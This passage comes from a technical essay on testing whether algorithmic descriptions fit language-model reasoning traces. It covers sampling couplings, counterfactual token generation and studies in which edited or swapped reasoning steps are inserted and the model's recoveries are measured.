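Take the point in the puzzle where 3 and 35 have failed and the search is back at 3, 5, 7 with 5×7 already tried. Many texts translate to this state. The following probabilities for the next move are invented:

| Text so far | 3×7 | 7×3 | 3×5 | Either way of making 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| terse | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
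| wordy | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| wordy, with 35+3 checked twice | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The first two texts order the factors differently but give 21 the same total probability, so we can group them. The third can't be grouped with them, because a model that has just checked a sum twice is more likely to move on to 3×5, and the translated state doesn't record the check.

Ordinary runs might not reveal the problem. If half of them include the repeated check by this point, a description that gives 21 a probability of 0.7 fits the overall frequency exactly. Suppose a researcher then inserts the repeated check into every trace, and the model continues as if it had generated the check itself. The frequency of 21 falls to 0.6, so the description fails.

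We could repair the description by adding a variable for whether the model has repeated a check. Each repair makes the algorithm more complicated, and if we continue until the translated state contains the whole text and cache, the condition holds trivially and the description explains nothing. We could instead tolerate some error per move, but these errors can accumulate as before.

If the condition holds for every state, including edited ones, it covers runs of any length, just as in the deterministic case. This requires the sampler to draw a fresh random number for every token, so that earlier draws can affect later moves only through the state. In practice, researchers can't add up the probabilities of every way to word a move, so they estimate the total from rollouts.

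### Should the algorithm itself involve chance?

The depth-first search from the first section always tries the largest untried product next. To satisfy the step condition with this algorithm, a network must make 21 with certainty in every state that translates to this point, and only its wording may vary. A network that makes 21 in 80% of rollouts has a total variation distance of 0.2 from the algorithm at this choice. The KL divergence is infinite, because the algorithm gives 3×5 a probability of zero and the network sometimes writes it. A single rollout that departs from the algorithm shows that the deterministic description is not exact, though it may still be a good approximation.

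A random algorithm can do better. We can put its randomness in an extra input, like the starting state of Simmons's coin, or in its rules, as Rischel and Weichwald do. They point out that probabilities in the rules are enough for their purposes because they don't consider counterfactuals.

Chance in the algorithm also makes it easier to fit a description that explains little. If a researcher sets a separate probability for every translated state after looking at the rollouts, the resulting table will match ordinary runs however the network works. A rule with few numbers is easier to prove wrong. Suppose the proposed search takes the next move on its list 80% of the time and otherwise skips to the one after it. At this point in the puzzle, it tries 3×7 in 80% of runs and 3×5 in 20%. If we remove 3×7 from the list, 3×5 becomes the next move, and its probability should rise to 80%. This prediction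 tests the rule because the researcher could not have fitted that figure to ordinary runs.

Where the moves vary between rollouts, the algorithm needs to include random choices, and the researcher should fix their probabilities before intervening. Those probabilities also depend on the sampler's settings. If a single token decides between two moves, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 changes odds of 4 to 1 into 16 to 1, which raises the probability of the likelier move from 80% to 94%.

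Greedy decoding makes the loop deterministic, but it can also change the model's behavior. With Simmons's coin, it turned a model that was one percentage point away from fair into one that never wrote "Tails". In the puzzle, it would turn a preference for 3×7 into a certainty, as long as the most likely token at every position belongs to that move. The deterministic search would then pass a test that it fails under sampling.

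Greedy decoding also distorts the effects of interventions. An edit that lowers the probability of 3×7 from 0.80 to 0.55 has a large effect on sampled runs but none on the greedy run, while one that lowers it from 0.51 to 0.49 barely affects sampled runs but changes the greedy run's continuation.

The greedy trace may also be unrepresentative. If each token has a probability of 0.95, sampling would produce that exact 2,000-token text about three times in $10^{45}$ runs. A greedy run is still useful for checking whether a component can carry a variable. To extend the result to sampled runs, a researcher has to repeat the intervention under sampling and compare distributions.

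## Can one say what the same run would have done differently?

A researcher can sample many rollouts after an intervention to learn what tends to happen when a step changes. Someone reading a single trace may instead want to know what that same run would have done. Suppose a model working on the puzzle has 3 and 35 left and writes 35−3. Would it still have subtracted in that run if the leftover number had been 9? A fresh rollout after the edit can't answer this because it uses new random draws. Causal theorists call the question about many runs interventional and the question about one run counterfactual.

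Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, illustrate the difference with a model that has named blue as its favourite colour. To find out what it would have written after "purple", we have to replace the word and also make the sampler behave as it did the first time. But the new word changes the probabilities of later tokens, and we can't tell from the original text what the sampler would have done with the new probabilities. A fixed sampling function like the one Simmons uses would settle this, but there are many such functions. A rule for sharing random numbers between an actual run and an altered one is called a coupling.

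### Adding noise to every score

The coupling that both main papers on this question use is Gumbel-max, the method that adds noise to each token's score and picks the largest total. With $g_{t,v}$ for the separate noise of each token $v$ at position $t$, the rule is

$$w_t = \arg\max_v \left( \frac{z_v}{T} + g_{t,v} \right)$$

The noise comes from the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below $x$ is $e^{-e^{-x}}$. With this noise, each token $v$ is chosen with probability exactly $p(v)$.

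We can see why by picturing a race in which each token's finishing time is drawn from an exponential distribution with rate $p(v)$. A token's chance of finishing first is its share of the total rate, which is $p(v)$ because the rates add up to 1. The negative logarithm of the finishing time is $\log p(v)$ plus Gumbel noise, so the token that finishes first also has the largest noisy score.

In the altered run, the network computes new scores and the noise stays the same. Chatzi and colleagues avoid storing the noise by saving the state of the random number generator at each step and regenerating the noise when they need it. The construction also guarantees counterfactual stability: the altered run can switch to a different token only if the edit multiplied that token's probability by a larger factor than the original token's. If A goes from 0.6 to 0.7 and B from 0.4 to 0.3, a run that produced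 A must produce A again.

Chatzi and colleagues tested the method on answers to 2,000 questions from two models with about eight billion parameters each. In separate tests, they replaced one token in the first or second half of each answer and regenerated the text after it. Reusing the original noise kept the new text closer to the old than fresh noise did, but the text could still change a good deal. In a story about a Captain Lyra, they renamed her Maeve in the first sentence. The next sentence was identical, but the plot then diverged, and the captain was reunited with a lost love instead of losing everyone she cared about.

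### Inferring the noise from a finished text

Most texts come without a record of their random numbers. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how to sample noise that could have produced an observed text. From the text we know which token had the largest total of score and noise at each position, but not by how much. The algorithm first draws that token's total from a Gumbel distribution shifted by $\log \sum_v e^{z_v}$ (taking $T=1$), which is the distribution of the largest total. It then draws every other token's total from that token's own distribution, restricted to values below the largest total. Subtracting the scores leaves the noise. Many sets of noise fit the same text, so the altered text can differ each time we run the algorithm.

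They used this to look for side effects of edits to a network. An edit that makes the model place the Louvre in Rome, for example, shouldn't affect a sentence about moths. They gave the original model the first five words of Wikipedia sentences, sampled 500 continuations of up to 25 tokens, inferred the noise behind each one and reran it through the edited model. If an edit had no effect on the predictions, the continuation would come out identical. They measured the difference by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, scaled for length. MEMIT, which changes a stored fact by adjusting some of the network's weights, was the most precise method, but its two edits still gave distances of 10–15%. Steering and instruction tuning changed more, and in one sentence instruction tuning turned a weightlifter into a squash player.

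The edits also had unintended effects in sentences about the Louvre itself. Ravfogel and colleagues took 75 sentences that placed the museum in Paris and generated their counterparts from the edited model. Only 54.6% of the counterparts placed it in Rome, and some changed other details too. In one, the museum's founding moved from 1308 to 1108 and its founder became a pope.

These results are good evidence that the edits affect unrelated text, but it is hard to tell from the distances how large the side effects are. As Ravfogel and colleagues note, small differences in token choice accumulate quickly, so a slight change in probability near the start of a sentence can produce as large a distance as a broad change in what the model has learned. The distance also depends on the coupling. When Chatzi and colleagues replaced Gumbel-max with a sampler that divides the interval from 0 to 1 among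 the tokens, the altered texts moved further from the originals, though not as far as with fresh noise. Comparing the two models' next-token probabilities along the original sentences would avoid both problems, because it requires no second text.

### The same probabilities, different answers

Suppose that a model chooses between three tokens, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. In the puzzle, these tokens might be the signs +, − and × after "35". An intervention changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. If the actual run produced B, what it would have produced under the intervention depends on the coupling.

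If the sampler divides the interval in the order A, B, C, then B covers 0.5 to 0.8 in the actual run. After the intervention, C covers everything from 0.5 to 1. Whichever random number led to B now leads to C, so the altered run gives C with certainty.

For Gumbel-max, we can use the race. B finished first at some time $m$, and the first finishing time in a race with total rate 1 has an exponential distribution with rate 1. C finished later, at $m + x$, where $x$ has rate 0.2. The intervention raises C's rate from 0.2 to 0.5, which multiplies its finishing time by 0.4. B's time doesn't change, and A becomes slower, so A still can't win. B stays ahead of C if $0.4(m+x) > m$, or $x > 1.5m$. The probability of this is

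$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-0.2 \times 1.5\,m}\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-0.3m}\big] = \frac{1}{1.3} = \frac{10}{13}$$

The altered run therefore keeps B with probability 10/13, about 77%, and gives C with probability 3/13.

| Coupling | A, given that the run produced B | B | C | All runs that keep their token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| interval in the order A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 40% |
| interval in the order B, A, C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 70% |
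| Gumbel-max | 0 | 10/13 | 3/13 | 63% |
| fresh draw | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 29% |

All four rules give the right probabilities before the intervention and, averaged over all runs, after it, so we cannot choose between them by experimenting on outputs, however many rollouts we draw. In statistical terms, the counterfactual probabilities are not identifiable. The two interval rules give opposite answers even though they differ only in the order of the tokens, which is a detail of the software.

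The condition that the network and the algorithm agree for every value of the random inputs therefore tests the sampler as well as the network. An algorithm that always keeps its choice of B under this intervention could satisfy the condition with the second sampler but would fail it with the first, even though the network's weights and output probabilities are the same in both cases.

Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel-max with a theorem from the psychology of choice. If a choice among more than two options is made by adding independent noise from the same distribution to each option's fixed score and taking the largest total, then only Gumbel noise gives the probabilities that language models use. Gumbel-max removes the dependence on token order, but this defense assumes that choices work this way, and they describe that assumption as an appeal to precedent. Other couplings also satisfy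 counterfactual stability and can give different answers.

Some claims about a single run hold under every coupling. If an event has probability $p$ before an intervention and $q$ after it, then among the runs where it happened, the share where it would still have happened lies between

$$\max\left(0, \frac{p+q-1}{p}\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \min\left(1, \frac{q}{p}\right)$$

For B, with $p = q = 0.3$, these limits are 0 and 1, so the probabilities alone don't narrow the answer at all. If a model instead backtracks in 90% of unaltered runs and in 5% of runs after we change the leftover number, then at most 5.6% of the runs that backtracked would still have done so with the changed number. The choice of coupling therefore matters most where no option is close to certain, which in a search is where the model chooses between moves.

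### From tokens to meanings

A coupling of tokens can also preserve a token whose meaning has changed. In an example from *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, a model playing a text game sees a bear and picks option 2, which is to hide. In an altered scene, the animal is a lion and option 2 is to face it. The noise inferred from the first choice favours the token "2", so it makes the reckless option more likely, although the original choice was cautious.

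The paper therefore applies the counterfactual to the meaning of an action. It introduces a variable $Y$, here cautious or courageous, that depends on both the action and the scene. From the observed meaning, the method infers the noise behind $Y$ and uses it to find the probability of each meaning $y'$ in the altered scene $s'$. It then returns to the available actions $a'$ by Bayes' rule:

$$P(a' \mid y', s') = \frac{P(y' \mid s', a')\,P(a' \mid s')}{P(y' \mid s')}$$

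This needs only samples from the model, not its internal scores. The categories can come from human labels or a second language model.

In one experiment, the team steered GPT-2 XL from writing biographies of men towards biographies of women, and tracked the person's profession in 250 texts. The most likely profession differed between the original and altered texts in 4% of cases, compared with 40% for the token-level method. In another experiment, they replaced the last token of prompts taken from Reddit comments and tracked the emotion. With GPT-2 XL, the emotion changed in 2% of cases, compared with 32% for the token-level method. With a small Llama model, the figures were 5% and 37%, or 41% and 67% when a second language model chose the categories.

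The figures show that the method keeps a chosen meaning stable, as it was built to do, but not that its altered texts are closer to what the model would have written. If steering changes which professions the model associates with a person, a method that holds the profession steady will hide that side effect. The paper also proves that averaging over the noise recovers the model's ordinary probabilities in the altered scene, so we can't use outputs to choose between this method and the token-level one either.

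Someone still has to choose what a move means. Suppose a run of the puzzle has returned to 3, 5, 7 and writes 3×7, and we ask what it would have done if 3×7 had not been on its list. If the move meant "take the next move on the list", the run would have written 3×5. If it meant "make 21", no remaining move does that. The first reading fits depth-first search, but whether the network follows that search is the point in dispute.

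### When the altered run is one token longer

Token-level couplings have a further problem in long traces because they assign noise by position. In the terse trace of the puzzle, the model writes the 7 of 3×7 at token 27, where it could have written 5. If an altered run contains one extra token before this point, the choice between 7 and 5 moves to token 28, where the stored noise originally produced an equals sign. Almost any noise would have produced an equals sign there, so this noise carries practically no information about 7 and 5, and the model chooses between them as if by a fresh draw. The noise that originally favoured 7 now applies to the multiplication sign, where it makes no difference.

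One extra token causes the same mismatch at every later position. The noise is still fixed, but it no longer preserves the choices made in this run. A related problem, which Chatzi and colleagues explain in a footnote, is that reusing a random seed isn't enough when two inputs differ in length.

Their definition handles one case, in which the researcher replaces everything up to a given step with text of any length and the run continues with the noise of the next step. This is probably why they could delete the word "trusty" from the first sentence of the Lyra story and get back the same story up to its last few words. The definition doesn't help if the model itself later uses an extra token, which is very likely in a reasoning trace, since a changed number may take more tokens to write and a changed result may prompt a comment.

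We could assign noise to events instead of positions, so that the second product of two starting numbers gets the same noise wherever it appears. This would need a rule for recognising events, like the one for matching steps between traces, and different rules would produce different altered runs. There would also be no noise to reuse if the altered run tried a move that the actual run never reached. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* had the same problem when it applied the token-level method to games where the altered scene had more options than the original, and it filled in the missing values with zeros. Drawing new noise would be more natural, but that part of the altered run would then have no connection to the actual one.

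### Two ways to live without a unique answer

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that we can simply run the model again. In his account, each token is a random variable, with no hidden noise that determines it in advance. The original run is evidence only of what happened in the contexts that occurred. Changing the prompt changes the context of every later token, so the counterfactual probabilities are the model's ordinary probabilities given the new prompt. By the same reasoning, if we edit a trace partway through, we keep the text before the edit and resample everything after it.

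This makes counterfactuals easy to compute, even for a model that outsiders can access only through its text. But suppose we change a comma in the prompt and the probabilities of A, B and C stay at exactly 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. A run that produced B then has only a 30% chance of producing it again, which many people would find odd. Gumbel-max and both interval rules would keep B. The result may seem odd because people think of the sampler as a machine with a hidden setting, and real samplers do have one, because they use pseudo-random numbers. Beckers replies that modelling those numbers faithfully would mean modelling the details of the generator and its seed, which no one intends as part of the language model.

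I think Beckers's answer is sufficient for deciding whether an algorithm describes the network. If the model searches depth-first, changing the pool or the list should have predictable effects at predictable rates, and fresh rollouts can test those predictions. Fresh rollouts are less satisfying for deciding whether a particular slip caused a particular wrong answer. In that case, we can report how likely the wrong answer was with and without the slip, along with the limits that hold for every coupling.

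The other option is to adopt a coupling as a convention. Beckers also allows this, and describes counterfactual stability as a bias towards similar outputs that suits some purposes and not others. For example, it hinders a search for a small prompt change that leads to a very different output. He also reports that follow-up work by Chatzi's group uses coupled runs so that comparing models takes fewer samples.

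The saving comes from subtraction. To estimate how an intervention changes the probability of an event from $p$ to $q$, we can sample pairs of runs, one with the intervention and one without, and average the differences. The variance of each difference is

$$p(1-p) + q(1-q) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}$$

where $\mathrm{Cov}$, the covariance, is positive if the event tends to happen in both runs of a pair or in neither. For token B, the variance is 0.42 with fresh draws and 0.14 with Gumbel-max, so Gumbel-max needs a third as many pairs for the same precision. With the interval in the order A, B, C, B never occurs in both runs of a pair. The variance rises to 0.60, which is worse than using no coupling at all.

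The average difference is the same under every coupling, so the choice of coupling here affects only how much computation the experiment needs. Other quantities depend on it. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 generate records of fictional people, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the later entries with the same noise. Income stayed the same or fell for most men and stayed the same or rose for most women, although the median incomes of men and women in the original records were equal. Unlike the average change in income, the share of people whose income stayed the same depends on the coupling, so a report of that share should name the coupling.

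Coupling probably reduces variance less in long traces. Once the two runs differ in length or content, their shared noise no longer leads to similar token choices, and the covariance for late events such as the final answer may fall close to zero. Experiments so far haven't measured this for reasoning traces. Ravfogel and colleagues generated at most 25 tokens at a time, and Chatzi and colleagues instructed their models to keep replies short. A small pilot on the traces of interest would show whether the difference between two runs varies less when they are coupled than when they are sampled independently.

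## What follows if the model notices an edit to its reasoning and corrects it?

The simplest way to intervene on a trace is to rewrite part of it and let the model continue. Suppose a model has solved another puzzle, making 26 from 2, 8 and 10. Its depth-first search tries 8×10 and 2×10 without success, then makes 2×8=16, which leaves 10, and stops at 16+10=26. We can write this pool of 16 and 10 into the trace on 3, 5 and 7 by changing "5×7=35. That leaves 3." to "5×7=16. That leaves 10." The search should then add the two numbers, get 26 and stop.

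A real model may instead write "Wait, 5×7 is 35" and go on as before with 35+3=38. This is a mismatch under the step condition, because the algorithm's next move from 16 and 10 is to add them. But depth-first search may still be the right description. A person searching this way would also stop at "5×7=16", and nobody would conclude that they weren't searching.

Researchers call text on-policy if the model sampled it in that context, and off-policy if someone else wrote or edited it. In several experiments, researchers have inserted off-policy errors into models' written reasoning and measured how often the models recover.

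### What models do with an altered step

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters, mainly Gemma 2 9B, on GSM8K (school word problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks). They kept the 7,691 questions that Gemma had answered correctly in at least three written steps. They altered one step a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. In GSM8K they changed a number or an operator. In the other two sets they changed claims, for example by confidently asserting a wrong answer or ruling out the right one.

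They sorted 21,238 continuations into three outcomes. In silent bypass, the model continues with correct reasoning and doesn't mention the altered step. In self-correction, it points out the error and recovers. In error propagation, it follows the altered step to a wrong answer. If "she buys 3 more apples" becomes "she buys 7 more", the three outcomes might be "so she has 8 apples", "wait, the problem says 3" and "she now has 12 apples". Overall, 45.3% of continuations were silent bypass, 26.9% self-correction and 27.8% error propagation, with large differences between the tasks:

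| Task | Accuracy without edits | Silent bypass | Self-correction | Error propagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu conclude that the written steps constrain the answer more as tasks get harder for the model. Their best evidence comes from within MMLU, where the format and the kinds of alteration are the same for every subject. Error propagation there ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts. They report that difficulty accounts for 98.8% of the variation their regression explains, and the type of alteration for only 0.8%. This probably understates the effect of type. On multistep arithmetic, false claims led to a wrong answer in 18.6% of continuations, while changed numbers did so in 64.5%. The regression includes only the changed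 numbers from this task, which it treats as the highest level of difficulty, so part of the effect of type is counted as an effect of difficulty.

Llama 3.1 8B was less accurate than Gemma on all three sets and followed the altered step more often, in 57.2% of continuations. A seven-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning followed it in only 2.7% to 16.8%, depending on the task. But this model's altered steps were the numbered ones that come after its extended thinking, so if the thinking was still in the context, the model could have taken the answer from there.

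### How much the rates depend on the judge and the error

The 27% figure for self-correction depends heavily on the instructions given to the judge, Claude Haiku, a language model that classified the continuations a simple keyword rule couldn't. The instructions counted a continuation as self-correction if it calculated with the correct value, even if it never mentioned the error. Such a continuation better fits the definition of silent bypass. When Jia and Mu tried four versions of the instructions on the 15,336 continuations that had not propagated the error, the share classified as silent bypass ranged from 4.0% to 89.2%.

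Two people then labelled 500 continuations independently and agreed on 97.4% of them. They judged 86 of the 119 continuations whose main label was self-correction to be silent bypass. The sample contained extra disputed cases, so this proportion doesn't apply to the whole dataset. However, the version of the instructions that gave 89.2% produced the labels closest to theirs, and under that version self-correction makes up at most about 8% of all continuations.

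Error propagation is easier to recognise, but the scoring was still sometimes wrong. Of 35 sampled BIG-Bench Hard continuations labelled as error propagation, 14 had reached the right answer, but the program that extracted answers had misread them.

In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested seven models. Each model wrote the first 100 tokens of a solution. Llama 3.1 405B then introduced one error into this opening, with instructions to make a minimal change that would lead to a wrong answer. The tested model continued from the altered opening as if it had written it, and Llama 3.1 405B judged the final answer. In another version, every model continued from the same openings, which Llama 3.1 405B had written and altered. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on MATH-500, a set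 of competition problems.

| Model | GSM8K, no error | GSM8K, own opening | GSM8K, other model's opening | MATH-500, no error | MATH-500, own opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R7B | 88.0 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 59.0 | 18.0 |
| Nemo 12B | 87.7 | 9.3 | 9.2 | 45.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 90.8 | 12.1 | 16.3 | 57.8 | 25.4 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 95.2 | 66.4 | 24.0 | 85.5 | 61.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.4 | 43.1 | 46.4 | 75.0 | 52.2 |
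| Qwen 2.5 72B | 95.1 | 41.8 | 39.0 | 85.1 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 87.0 | 91.9 | 90.0 |

On GSM8K, Gemma 2 9B reached the right answer after 96% of Jia and Mu's alterations, while the larger Gemma 2 27B did so after only 12% of those made by Silver and colleagues. The kind of error probably explains much of the gap. Silver and colleagues asked for errors that would make the result wrong, and one of the examples in their instructions also updates the calculation to fit the error. In Jia and Mu's study, 78% of the GSM8K alterations swapped an operator. If a swap leaves the old result in place, as when 5+3=8 becomes 5−3=8, the model can recover by copying the 8.

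The studies also had different results on how problem difficulty affects recovery. Relative to their accuracy on unaltered problems, all seven models in the second study recovered more often on MATH-500 than on the easier GSM8K. Perhaps later steps depend less on the first 100 tokens in a long solution. A recovery rate describes how a model responds to a particular kind of error, so it isn't a general measure of how much the text matters.

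All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. DeepSeek-R1, the strongest of them, nearly always recovered, so corrections are likely to be common in experiments on newer reasoning models.

### Three readings of a correction

When a model responds to our edit with "Wait, 5×7 is 35", depth-first search may be the wrong description of what the model is doing. It may also be an incomplete one, because the model also runs a routine that checks earlier steps. Or the edit may have created a state the algorithm doesn't cover, since no correct search on 3, 5 and 7 reaches 16 and 10.

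We can use an edit that contains no error to test whether the algorithm is wrong. Suppose the puzzle is to make 10 from 2, 3 and 4, which has two solutions, 3×4−2 and 2×3+4. The search tries 3×4 first and finds 12−2=10. We replace "3×4=12. That leaves 2." with "2×3=6. That leaves 4." The new line is true and uses the puzzle's own numbers, so there is nothing to correct, and the search should write 6+4=10 and stop. If the model goes back to 3×4 instead, a check for errors can't explain it, so either the algorithm is wrong or the written numbers don't stand for the pool. This edit can still expose a network that had selected 3×4−2 before it wrote anything, because that network would probably go back to 3×4 too.

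If the model passes that test, we need to try edits with different kinds of errors to decide whether the algorithm needs a checking routine or a limit on its scope. With a checking routine, we can predict which errors the model will correct and which it will build on. If the algorithm doesn't apply after such edits, we can't use it to predict what the model will do, and the model might react to anything unusual, including a correct step in an unfamiliar style.

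Researchers can legitimately exclude contradictory edits from the scope, since an exact transformation covers only the allowed interventions. But they have to choose which edits to allow before the experiment, and excluding some narrows the claim. Models also make mistakes of their own, and a description that excludes every contradiction can't cover what happens after those mistakes.

### A check that explains every failure

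The description becomes very hard to refute if we add a checking routine after seeing the results. Suppose we edit 100 traces to contain 16 and 10. The model finishes with 16+10=26 in 30 runs, goes back to 35 and 3 in 60, and does something else in 10. Depth-first search alone matches 30 runs. If we add a check and claim that it fired in exactly the 60 runs that went back, the description matches 90. It could match all 100 runs of the network that settled on 3×7+5 at the start. That network always ignores the edited pool, so we could describe it as a depth-first search whose check always fires.

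To restore the test, we have to fix in advance when the check fires. Let $a$ be the algorithm's state, $F(a)$ the next step of the search and $R(a)$ a repair. With a rule $c$ that is 1 when the check fires and 0 otherwise, the extended algorithm is

$$F'(a) = \begin{cases} R(a) & \text{if } c(a) = 1 \\ F(a) & \text{if } c(a) = 0 \end{cases}$$

The state must now contain everything the check uses, so the pool and the lists of untried moves are no longer enough. The algorithm must also store which move produced the 16, to detect that 5×7=16 is wrong, and the numbers in the prompt, to detect that the 10 doesn't belong.

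These are two different checks. One compares each written result with the correct one, and the other asks whether each number comes from the prompt or from an earlier result. They lead to different predictions for the trace on 3, 5 and 7:

| Edited line | Search without a check | Search that checks arithmetic | Search that checks where numbers come from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5×7=16. That leaves 10. | 16+10=26, stop | repair | repair |
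| 5×7=23. That leaves 3. | 23+3=26, stop | repair | 23+3=26, stop |
| 2×8=16. That leaves 10. | 16+10=26, stop | 16+10=26, stop | repair |
| 3×5=15. That leaves 7. | 15+7=22 | 15+7=22 | 15+7=22 |

If the model repairs the first two lines and builds on the last two, its behavior fits the search that checks arithmetic and contradicts the other two searches. If it also goes back after 3×5=15, its behavior contradicts all three. When text is sampled, the rule gives a probability of repair. We could measure how often the model repairs wrong products in other puzzles and, if the rate were 70%, predict the same rate here. Ordinary runs of such an easy puzzle would contain too few errors to estimate this rate.

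An even stronger test is to disable the check and repeat the edit. The search should then follow the edited pool to 16+10=26, while the settled network should still end with 21+5=26. Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, disabled a check in a model that solves the same kind of puzzle. They had trained this three-billion-parameter model to write one attempt after another and mark each as working or missing the target. Of its 576 attention heads, the separate units that carry out attention, 33 directed at least a tenth of their attention to the target number when the model reached a correct solution. Switching off just three of them made the model reject its correct solutions and keep searching in nearly all of 300 test cases.

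The result was less clear in a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters. With 351 attention heads switched off, the model usually rejected the correct solution at first, but then wrote "Wait" and accepted it, which suggests that other parts of the network can do the same check. This check compares an attempt with the target, so it would accept 16+10=26 and is not the check we need. Still, the experiment makes it plausible that a researcher can specify a checking routine, find it in the network and test it separately from the search.

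### What sets off a correction

A rule such as "repair every wrong product" is probably too simple for real models. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors, such as "1+1 is 3", either in the user's message or in the model's own reply. Across 14 models without special training for extended reasoning, accuracy was on average 64.5% lower when the error was in the model's reply, a gap called the "blind spot". Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. These models could recognise many of the errors but often continued past them in their own text, so a rule based only on the arithmetic would predict far too many repairs.

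Models also react to text that is merely unusual. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) made seven kinds of edit to the traces of nine reasoning models. The models recovered in most cases. About 15% of sentences in unaltered traces expressed doubt, but this share rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. After a correct step that another model had written, one model wrote, "Wait, actually, that's correct", and continued.

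This correct step is a useful control because it is off-policy but contains no error. In eight of the nine models, a wrong step lengthened the rest of the trace more than the correct one did, so the models reacted to more than the change of author. But in all nine, a paragraph from Wikipedia lengthened it more than a wrong step did. The models' reactions seem to depend partly on the error and partly on how out of place the text is. Errors may have a larger effect than these results suggest, because some of the "wrong" steps may have been right. The example of a wrong step that von Recum and colleagues print correctly restates the problem.

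The style of the reasoning also affects how the model continues. When von Recum and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the trace up to that point without changing its content, the share of doubtful sentences in the continuation fell to about 8%. Accuracy also fell, more consistently than after any other edit. Silver and colleagues found that on GSM8K, QwQ recovered from its own altered openings in 66.4% of cases, but from another model's in only 24.0%. They attribute the difference to the unfamiliar style.

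Two texts can therefore contain the same pool and the same error but differ in how likely the model is to repair it. This violates the step condition for sampled text unless the algorithm's state also records features such as style and authorship. An experimenter can reduce the problem by writing edits in the model's own format and including correct edits as controls. If the model goes back after 40% of wrong edits and 15% of correct ones, only the 25-point difference is evidence that it checks for errors. Silver and colleagues suggest choosing wrong continuations that the model gives a high probability, which would make the errors more like its own.

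### The same answer by different routes

After the edit to 16 and 10, a model could reach 21+5=26 in at least three ways. It could write 35+3=38 without comment and continue from there. It could write "Wait, 5×7 is 35" and then do the same. Or it could write 16+10=26, notice that the puzzle has no 10, and go back. All three runs end with the correct answer, but they give different evidence about whether the model uses the written steps to compute it.

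If the model writes 35+3 without mentioning the edit, the edited numbers didn't determine its next move. It may have multiplied 5 by 7 again, taken the 3 from the prompt or had the whole solution in its cached activations. This is evidence against treating the written pool as the algorithm's pool. It doesn't prove that the model ignores the written numbers in ordinary runs, because it could use them when they agree with the prompt and rely on the prompt when they don't. Jia and Mu's description of reasoning on easy tasks as *decorative* may therefore be too strong.

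If the model writes "Wait", the edit has changed what it writes next, so the network uses the edited text, at least to compare it with something else. The correction also puts 35 and 3 back into the text, and we would have to remove it to find out whether later steps depend on them. In the run that first writes 16+10=26, the text clearly determined the next step, and the algorithm predicted that step correctly before the check interrupted it.

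Examples from Silver and colleagues show how a final-answer score hides these differences. In one problem, a carton holds 15 servings of ice cream, but the altered opening gives 20. Command R7B continued with 60/15=4 and never mentioned the 20. In another, a 30% discount on a $100 bill was changed to 50%. Qwen 2.5 72B calculated a price of $50 from the altered figure, then pointed out that the problem gave 30% and corrected the price to $70. The grader had instructions to ignore errors in the reasoning, so both runs counted as successes. A test of whether the written value governs the next calculation would count only the second as a success.

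Some evidence suggests that silent and announced recoveries involve different mechanisms. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) added either 1 or 101 to an important number in a solution and labelled the continuations by hand. The larger error led to more recoveries in all three models they tested. In GPT-4, announced recoveries became more common and silent ones less common. A single mechanism could explain this if the model mentions only obvious errors. But in Claude 3 Opus, silent recoveries rose considerably while announced ones fell slightly, which is hard to explain this way.

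Yee and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on errors that appear once and errors that the text repeats. Repetition made announced recoveries rarer but affected silent ones less. This would make sense if silent recoveries depend less on the written numbers.

The final answer can also be the same when the model does follow the edit. In an example from Jia and Mu, the task is to evaluate "not True and False", and the altered step gives the value of "not True" as True. The model calculated "False and False" and answered False. Following the altered step would have given "True and False", which is also False, so only the intermediate line shows that the model didn't follow it.

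## Are internal states still meaningful after they are swapped in mid-generation?

Overwriting activations, like editing text, introduces a contradiction. Every word stays as the model wrote it, so there is no wrong line to correct, but the cache now holds the new value alongside many older activations that still carry the old one.

### One swap, two records

The base is the trace on 3, 5 and 7 just after "5×7=35. That leaves 3." The source is again the run on 9, 10 and 11, just after "10×11=110. That leaves 9." In a hypothetical 60-layer network, we copy the layer-20 activation at the final full stop from the source into the base. The network recomputes layers 21 to 60 at that position, and the program samples the next token from the altered scores.

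In that token's column, layers 21 and above can use the swapped activation. Layers 1 to 20 can't, and everything they collect from before the swap belongs to the base run. When the network has to write a number after "35+", the cache offers it conflicting information:

| Where attention can look | Leftover number |
|---|---|
| the prompt | 3, since 5 and 7 are used up |
| the words "That leaves 3" | 3 |
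| the full stop, below layer 20 | 3 |
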